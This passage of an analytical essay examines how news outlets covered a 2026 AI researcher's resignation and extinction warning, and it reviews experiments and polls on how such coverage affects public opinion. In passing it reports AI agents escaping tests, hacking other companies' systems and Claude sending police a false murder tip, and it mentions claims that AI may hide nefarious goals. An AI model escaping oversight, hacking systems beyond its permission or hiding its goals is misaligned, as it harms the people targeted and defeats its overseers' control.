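The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, so someone who reads five posts in a thread adds five to the total. When Zeteo collected the posts two days later, the one about killing us all had 24.1 million views and Hubinger's reply to it had 40.2 million.

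Jason Wolfe of OpenAI posted a more cautious warning, which got about 506,000 views, roughly one for every eighty of Hubinger's. He wrote that he didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction, but that humanity would be lucky to find a safe path at the current pace. His hedging may not explain the difference in views, because he also posted later and has a less striking job title.

In October reporters turned to matters they could check. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed an excellent follow-up investigation by Reuters, which found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside testers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed more misbehavior by its agents. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* led with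 a false tip that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved killing, and described Claude as having gone "rogue".

The subject was still in the news in early December. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Newsweek covered a Senate speech in which Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a ban on superintelligence. Each story had its own news peg, independent of Coxon. Attention therefore outlasted the week that set it off, as Downs would have predicted, though only a count of stories could show whether coverage settled at a higher level than before.

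### Four reports against the yardstick

When coverage was at its busiest, the Journal and the Associated Press reported the warnings well, while the two network broadcasts, on NBC and ABC, handled them badly. The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, because a hostile columnist chose the only quotations available from their broadcasts.

All four gave the story very prominent placement. The Journal had an exclusive, NBC put the warning in the first seconds of its program, and ABC led with it. In 2014 an editor would have been much more likely to give such a story to the science pages or a columnist.

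The range of sources was narrower than it looked. Huamani cites Coxon, Sanders, the UN human rights chief and two Anthropic employees who agreed with Coxon. On the other side, she cites only unnamed "skeptics" who suspect AI companies of making their products seem all-powerful. Nobody in her article disputes the forecast on technical grounds. NBC interviewed Josh Tyrangiel, a journalist at The Atlantic, who said people should be "extremely worried". ABC's opposing voice was Trump, who also offered no technical argument.

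Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, was a better opponent and easy to find. He published *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) two days after the thread. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-caused disasters seriously, including attacks on vital infrastructure. He believes Coxon was sincere.

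Lambert also explains the argument for recursive self-improvement, an updated version of I. J. Good's argument that the others mostly skipped. AI progress already depends heavily on AI tools, and these surpass people in some fields, such as mathematics, so progress could become too fast for anyone to monitor. Lambert objects that people would still have to build the models and decide which projects get computing power, and that AI remains weak at intuition and creativity. He expects what he calls "lossy" self-improvement, with gains that are real but far smaller than people at the companies predict.

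The Journal's opening paragraphs explain the mechanism best of the four, since Ramkumar says Coxon feared systems that improve themselves and spiral out of control. Huamani lists what such systems might be able to do, such as hacking anything and acquiring money and power. Neither passage explains why a system would use these abilities against people. Coxon didn't help much in his television interviews, where he described only means of doing harm, naming hacking, persuasion and bioweapons and asking viewers to imagine a million drones activating at once. The missing step is that a system could have goals its developers did not intend and cannot reliably detect.

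The coverage was weakest at testing claims, but the news agency did qualify one. Coxon had written about "the people building AI", as if they all agreed, and Huamani changed this to "some" of them. Each rewrite of the gallbladder robot story had done the opposite and dropped a qualification. Ramkumar, however, states as fact that the summer's hacks illustrated how AI can "adopt nefarious goals" and hide them. Melanie Mitchell and others had blamed bad security for the Hugging Face attack, so readers needed to know that Ramkumar's account was one interpretation.

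On ABC, Muir wrongly attributed the figure of more than 10 percent to "a former AI researcher". Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, where he was in charge of the problem he described as unsolved. His position was arguably the most newsworthy thing about the number, and viewers didn't hear it. A Fortune headline on AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) also wrongly referred to Coxon's "3 years of working at the lab". The three years covered both companies, and he had joined Anthropic only that year.

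Nobody could have verified Hubinger's percentage, which he presented as a personal opinion. But a reporter could have asked him what he would expect to see by the end of 2027 if he were right, and what would make him lower the figure. The same questions would have improved the interview with Coxon, because a prediction that things "could" be out of control by a certain date cannot turn out to be false.

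### Why this resignation spread

Lambert gives three reasons. The first is that the stakes had risen. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had since dried the ground out. The second is that fear sells, and the third is what he calls "opportunistic media coordination".

Fear alone can't explain the difference. Leike's and Sharma's warnings were frightening too, and the 2023 statement included the word "extinction". Fear may explain why Hubinger's number got more attention than everything else, but something must have made people more receptive to fear in September than in February.

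Coordination mattered more, because Coxon had arranged the Journal story before he posted, so other outlets could follow a respected newspaper from the first evening. Hinton had also gone to a newspaper, while Leike and Sharma simply posted. Lambert adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s main author, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the day the thread came out. Lambert also suspects, and says it is only a suspicion, that Coxon told AI safety groups about his plan in group chats and asked them to amplify it. Still, many campaigns had been better organized. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 had a professional organization behind it and a prince among its signers, yet it hardly changed coverage.

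The last of the three explanations, rising stakes, seems the strongest. Between February and September, AI agents had broken into real companies' computers, and Anthropic had restricted a model because of what it could do to software. But someone explaining a surge afterward could find rising stakes in almost any year since 2022. To use the explanation properly, a researcher would have to say in advance how many incidents are enough.

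Lambert mentions the replies from insiders but gives them little weight as a cause, and they probably deserve more. A company can answer one person's resignation with a statement about its safeguards. But within an hour and a half, a senior colleague who was staying had publicly agreed with Coxon, and others followed. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear "a common sentiment" among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that preventing such an outcome had been his day job. Their posts gave reporters new material every few hours and made it hard to dismiss Coxon as an eccentric. Neither Leike nor Sharma seems to have had this much support.

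### The publicist

On September 24, the online publication Pirate Wires reported in a post on X, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), that Coxon's interviews had been booked by DEY., a public relations firm whose clients include many prominent AI safety advocates. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organization, and had written in his original thread that the warning was not a marketing stunt.

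The Pirate Wires report relies entirely on unnamed sources. Several said the firm booked interviews for Coxon. Only one is cited for the more serious claim, that the firm had lined up interviews for Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If that is true, the firm knew about the announcement in advance.

Coxon's denial and the first claim could both be true. A person who suddenly has dozens of interview requests might well accept help that he didn't have on the day he resigned. The post doesn't give the date of the denial. If Coxon made it while the firm was arranging his interviews, it was misleading.

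Either way, viewers had a right to know who was arranging the interviews, just as they should know who funds a campaign. But it is easier for a publicist to book a guest on television than to get 40 million views for someone else's reply.

### What the critics said, and the newsrooms' defense

Critics attacked the coverage from opposite political directions. In a September 19 column, Fox News accused the networks of scaring viewers with "forecasts, not facts". That standard would rule out most reporting on future dangers, and Fox had contributed to the coverage itself when its anchor Bret Baier interviewed Coxon. An earlier Fox column made the more thoughtful point that journalists had little idea how serious the threat was, since even experts disagreed and reporters who cover politics and wars couldn't be expected to know. Hugh Linehan of The Irish Times evidently shared this uncertainty.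 The subheading of Linehan (2026), *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

Karl Bode, a technology journalist who distrusts both the industry and Trump, made the angriest version of the distraction argument and thought the press had served the powerful. He argued in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that the obsession with AI doom hid a deadlier problem, the collapse of the agencies that are supposed to regulate companies. Ten days later, he wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that reporters had repeated Coxon's claims with "zero evidence", and that doomsday stories let news outlets chase clicks without challenging the wealthy.

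Bode is right that much of the coverage gave people no reason to believe the warning other than the speaker's job. But he weakens his case with the carelessness he condemns. He writes that the press told people software had gained human-level awareness, but neither Coxon nor Hubinger claimed this, and their argument doesn't require it. He mocks Coxon for spending only four months at Anthropic and leaves out his time at OpenAI. He also complains that no journalist asked Coxon whom he had voted for, but the Journal had identified Coxon as British in its third paragraph, so he may not have had a vote.

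Bode predicted that nothing would change. He has been right so far about legislation, since Sanders's bill has not become law. He was less accurate in saying that nobody was really "pacing the frontier". On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and there is little reason to credit the press for it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

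The complaint about numbers came from Pull the Plug, a British campaign group that wants tighter control of AI. Jones wrote on its site that journalists "parrot the round numbers", although he believes that AI-built bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure are serious risks. He fears that constant hyperbole makes people less able to recognize the real ones. This is a good criticism, and the broadcasts bear it out. (Jones himself reports "more than 10 percent" as "a 10% chance", which shows how easily it happens.)

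Newsrooms do have a defense. The warnings contained two claims, that many people who build AI believe it could kill everyone and that those people are right. The first claim is factual and important if true, and reporters had good evidence for it. Named employees of the leading companies publicly said they believed this, and some may have risked their careers by doing so. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up the value of his shares for a one percent better chance of survival. It would have been odd for a newspaper to withhold this from readers because the second claim was unproved.

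The insiders were also unusual among sources with a stake in a technology, because they called their own work a mortal danger. Hubinger's admission that his company had no plan is hard to read as a sales pitch, although skeptics can argue that fear may also be good for business.

Even so, the defense is narrower than it seems. Zeteo gathered nine insiders under a headline about experts "Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon", but one of them, Wolfe, had declined to estimate the chance of extinction. Nine is also a small fraction of the thousands who work at these companies, and those who disagreed had less reason to post. Lambert, who talks to many of these employees, thinks a substantial group shares Coxon's views but isn't sure it is a majority. He also says Anthropic has an almost religious atmosphere that distorts people's judgment. He concedes that researchers there have repeatedly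 been right about how fast AI would improve, but this doesn't make them right about what comes next. Outlets that reported the insiders' belief on the first day therefore still had to examine it in the second week.

### What one episode can settle

Coxon's case shows that a warning about extinction does not need a famous messenger. Three years after people laughed at the subject in the White House briefing room, American television treated it as more than a joke or a film.

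The break-ins, the newspaper exclusive, the colleagues' replies, the Rogan interview and the approaching share sales all came within about two months, so their effects on the coverage can't be separated. Other researchers may also have resigned that summer with similar warnings and reached only a few thousand people.

The next departures offer the best chance to test what drives coverage. A researcher could list everyone who leaves a leading AI company with a public warning in the year after September 2026, before knowing how much coverage each person gets. They would then record whether a newspaper had the story in advance, whether senior colleagues agreed in public, and how recently an AI system had done something alarming. Twenty cases would be enough to find out whether Hubinger's reply mattered more than the Journal's exclusive, provided that some people had a newspaper exclusive or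 a colleague's public support but not both.

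## What coverage does to readers: experiments and polls

Three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The coverage did not necessarily cause this concern. Many of these people may already have been worried in August, and worried people may also have followed the news about Coxon most closely.

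### Why readers and non-readers are hard to compare

A poll can make a story look persuasive even if it changed nobody's mind, because people who are already worried may be more likely to read it. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether AI worries them and whether they read a story about Coxon. Half of the 400 who were already worried before he resigned read it, as did one in five of the other 600. If the story changed nobody's mind, the poll will still show that 62.5 percent of readers are worried (200 of 320), compared with 29 percent of non-readers (200 of 680).

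In an early YouGov poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Using AI may frighten people, or people who find AI interesting may both use it more and read more about its dangers.

Researchers can adjust for characteristics such as age, sex and politics, but this doesn't help much here. In a survey by the website Clearer Thinking, a statistical model based on such characteristics explained only 8 percent of the variation in how concerned people were about AI. Adjusting for them would therefore leave most of the variation unexplained.

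In an experiment, researchers randomly assign what each person reads. With enough people, the groups are alike on average before they read anything, even in ways nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the reading caused the difference.

### Extinction headlines and immediate harms

The best experiments on this subject test the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, an online research service. The first sampled 3,000 Americans in February, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third another 4,800 Americans in June.

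Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to see five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. Each headline came with a short opening text. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

In the first study, participants then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers later realized that this question might mix up two things, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

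The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. A lower number in the last column means the change is harder to explain by chance, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. These numbers are adjusted for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
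| Catastrophe: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophe: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
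| Immediate harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was modest, roughly equal to one person in four moving up one point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, though they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right about readers.

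The exception is the second study's result for impact, which matches what the distraction argument predicts. After reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because a biased hiring program seems minor compared with extinction. The third study did not reproduce this. Chance would not easily explain the difference between the two results, and there are at least two possible reasons for it. Half of the people in the second study were British, and each person rated only one example of each kind of danger, whereas those in the third study rated all the examples. The two results average to a drop of about 0.16 points, which could be chance.

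A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that there was no effect. But the third study's published figures imply that the headlines are unlikely to have lowered any of its ratings of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The paper's title is a little too confident, but the more careful claim in its text, that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction, is well supported.

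People also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, and AI as more capable of causing them. Polls show a similar pattern. In a survey from March 31 to April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 54 percent about the erosion of privacy, but only 18 percent about AI ending the human race. Even for the reinforcement of social biases, the least worrying of the 15 harms listed, 37 percent were very concerned.

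People rated catastrophic outcomes, immediate harms and even benefits as having about the same impact if they happened. This is odd, because few people who thought hard about it would say that a catastrophe for humanity matters about as much as a biased computer program. Some may have let their doubts that a catastrophe would happen lower their rating of its impact, which would make this measure less useful.

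### What the experiments leave of the distraction argument

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make readers care less about immediate harms. But participants were rating immediate harms that the questionnaire listed for them. In ordinary life readers get no such prompt, and someone who spends ten minutes reading about superintelligence may not read the story about facial recognition below it. When asked, that person could be just as worried about wrongful arrests as before and still know less about them. Letting people choose what to read next after an extinction story would be a more realistic test.

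Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether extinction stories take up editors' space or legislators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes made a similarly limited claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

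The experiments also differ from a media storm. Participants saw five headlines once and answered in the same survey, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted even a day. In September 2026, people heard similar warnings for weeks from friends, television and the president's critics. Repetition might have made the effect much larger, or people might have stopped listening. All the participants were American or British. Outlets in Africa mentioned long-term risk less often than those elsewhere, so readers there may respond differently to a subject they have rarely seen in the news. Very little research has examined this outside rich countries.

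### Smaller experiments, and some missing ones

An earlier experiment found almost no effect. In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) edited a New York Times article about software that recognizes emotions into four versions and randomly assigned them to 176 students at an American university. One version used a "social progress" frame, in which the software helped doctors and nutritionists. Another used a "Pandora's box" frame, in which insurers charged depressed customers more and bosses reprimanded bored employees. The third used both frames, and the fourth used neither.

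Neither frame alone changed the students' feelings or opinions. The two frames together produced more hope and enthusiasm, which was the only clear result. Obozintsev suggests that good news may be more persuasive when the writer also addresses people's worries. This is plausible, but she tested about a dozen outcomes in three ways each, and we would expect roughly 36 tests to produce one or two apparent effects by chance.

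With only about 44 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found with thousands of people. It also provides little evidence about long-term risk, because the "Pandora's box" article, despite its name, was about privacy and unfair treatment at work. The students' comments about what came to mind when they heard about AI are more relevant. They suggested to Obozintsev that the killer robots of films and television had given the students a foundation for understanding the real technology.

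Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that the results support their advice that campaigners avoid the subject of extinction. This is consistent with the Zurich experiments, because a story can make people slightly more worried about extinction without making them do anything about it.

Two experiments that would be more useful to journalists do not seem to have been published. One would give people the same warning from different speakers, such as an employee who is staying at an AI company, one who has just resigned, and a professor with no commercial interest. It could show whether Evan Hubinger's job made his number persuasive. The other would test whether a picture of a film robot makes a story about long-term risk less credible. The nearest evidence is from surveys in 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient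 AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that people were more concerned about "sentient" AI than about AI in general, and more concerned about AI that resembles people or animals.

### The same question before and after September 2026

No one can run an experiment on a media storm after it has happened, so the evidence on September comes from polls. Polls are most useful when pollsters ask the same question before and after the coverage. For several years, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In late 2024, 36 percent were very or somewhat concerned, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which appears to report the same question. By the beginning of April 2026, the figure was 45 percent.

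The April poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points. If the earlier poll had a similar margin, the nine-point rise has a margin of about 5.4, so it is probably real. The rise came before most people had heard of Coxon. At that pace, a little over half a point a month, the figure would have reached about 48 percent by mid-September even without the resignation. The baseline for a poll taken after the resignation should therefore be 48 percent rather than April's 45.

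YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives separate September figures for liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Three years later, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. If coverage alone had raised concern, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless they saw very different coverage. Up to 2024, right-wing outlets had mentioned long-term risk slightly more often than left-wing ones.

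People may be following politicians they trust, since Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had taken opposite sides. But some of the divide existed before then. In February 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned.

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked, before and after the storm, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In the September release, 53 percent of Americans thought it would, little changed from March. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, reported a rapid increase in concern about AI. Both can be right, because people can become more afraid of extinction without changing what they expect from AI in their daily lives. The Zurich experiments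 found something similar.

Worry about immediate harms was also rising before September. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported growing concern among Americans in general, including about job losses. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the next ten years, up from 73 percent a year earlier.

Anthropic's survey *The AI expectations gap* found that 39 percent of US adults, and 91 percent of the Anthropic employees who responded, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Although the survey came out on October 16, Anthropic polled both groups in August, before the warnings, so the results don't show what people thought after them.

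Most of these polls also rely on people who volunteered for online panels. If such panels contain too many frequent users of AI, and frequent users worry more, the polls will overstate how worried the country is. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) uses a randomly selected panel. It put the same questions about AI to about 1,300 adults in early spring and again in summer 2026. If the center asks them once more, the answers will be a better guide to what changed in September than anything available now. They still won't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the break-ins themselves.

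### How the wording changes the answer

The full poll answers cast considerable doubt on the apparent 28-point rise in fear of extinction, from 45 percent in YouGov's April poll to 73 percent in Quinnipiac's September poll.

| | YouGov, April 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" |
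| Very concerned | 18% | 38% |
| Somewhat concerned | 27% | 35% |
| Not very, or not so, concerned | 22% | 14% |
| Not at all concerned | 16% | 11% |
| Not sure, or no answer | 18% | 2% |

The first difference is in the last row. Among people who gave a definite answer, 54 percent were concerned in the YouGov poll and 74 percent in the Quinnipiac poll. Counting only these people reduces the gap from 28 points to 20.

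The second difference is how the polls describe the danger. Someone fairly confident that engineers will keep AI under control can still be concerned that it "could potentially threaten" human survival, but has less reason to be concerned that it "will cause the end" of the human race. Some of the remaining 20 points must come from this wording, and some may come from a real change in opinion, but the two polls can't show how much each contributes.

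Poll results can differ widely even without a media storm. In October 2025, 53 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Eight months later, only 27 percent of registered voters polled by The Argument magazine thought extinction from AI was likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Concern is unlikely to have halved by June 2026, when other polls showed it rising.

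Many people also seem to use "somewhat likely" to mean "possible". In the early YouGov survey, 44 percent said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 percent said the same of nuclear weapons and 25 percent of an alien invasion. If these answers were forecasts, they would imply that Americans were extremely pessimistic.

Voters can be concerned about AI without making it a priority. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent listed it as one of their two most important issues. The headline's conclusion that the rest "don't care" is a little unfair, because a voter may care about five or six issues. But if press coverage had been raising AI on the public's agenda before September, the effect was still small.

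### From readers back to newsrooms

In April, YouGov found that 2 percent of Americans had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 74 percent knew nobody who had. Yet 76 percent were at least somewhat concerned about AI replacing human jobs. Most of them must have got this worry from somewhere other than a layoff. News coverage is an obvious possible source, though coverage may also follow public concern.

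Another is the technology itself. By then 18 percent of Americans were using AI tools at least once a day. People who have watched a chatbot do their work in a minute can start wondering about the future without reading about it in a newspaper, and an editor with many such readers has an audience for warnings. This might also help explain why a little-known researcher's resignation attracted so much more attention in 2026 than it would have in 2016.

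The evidence on whether using AI makes people fear extinction is mixed, though. In March 2026, 18 percent of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28 percent of very conservative ones, yet it was liberals whose concern had grown (YouGov, 2026). In the poll MarketingProfs reported, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried than others (49 percent to 36). They may not actually have known more, since Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

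Polls also give news outlets something to report. CBS was one of the broadcasters covering AI in September, and it also covered the audience's reaction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people but wanted development slowed, not stopped.

Headlines sometimes overstated poll results, as they did with claims about robots and chatbots. In mid-September, three outlets covered what seems to have been the same poll, published by Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported below its headline that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), described this as fear. Two days later, Landymore's headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026),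 described it as terror.
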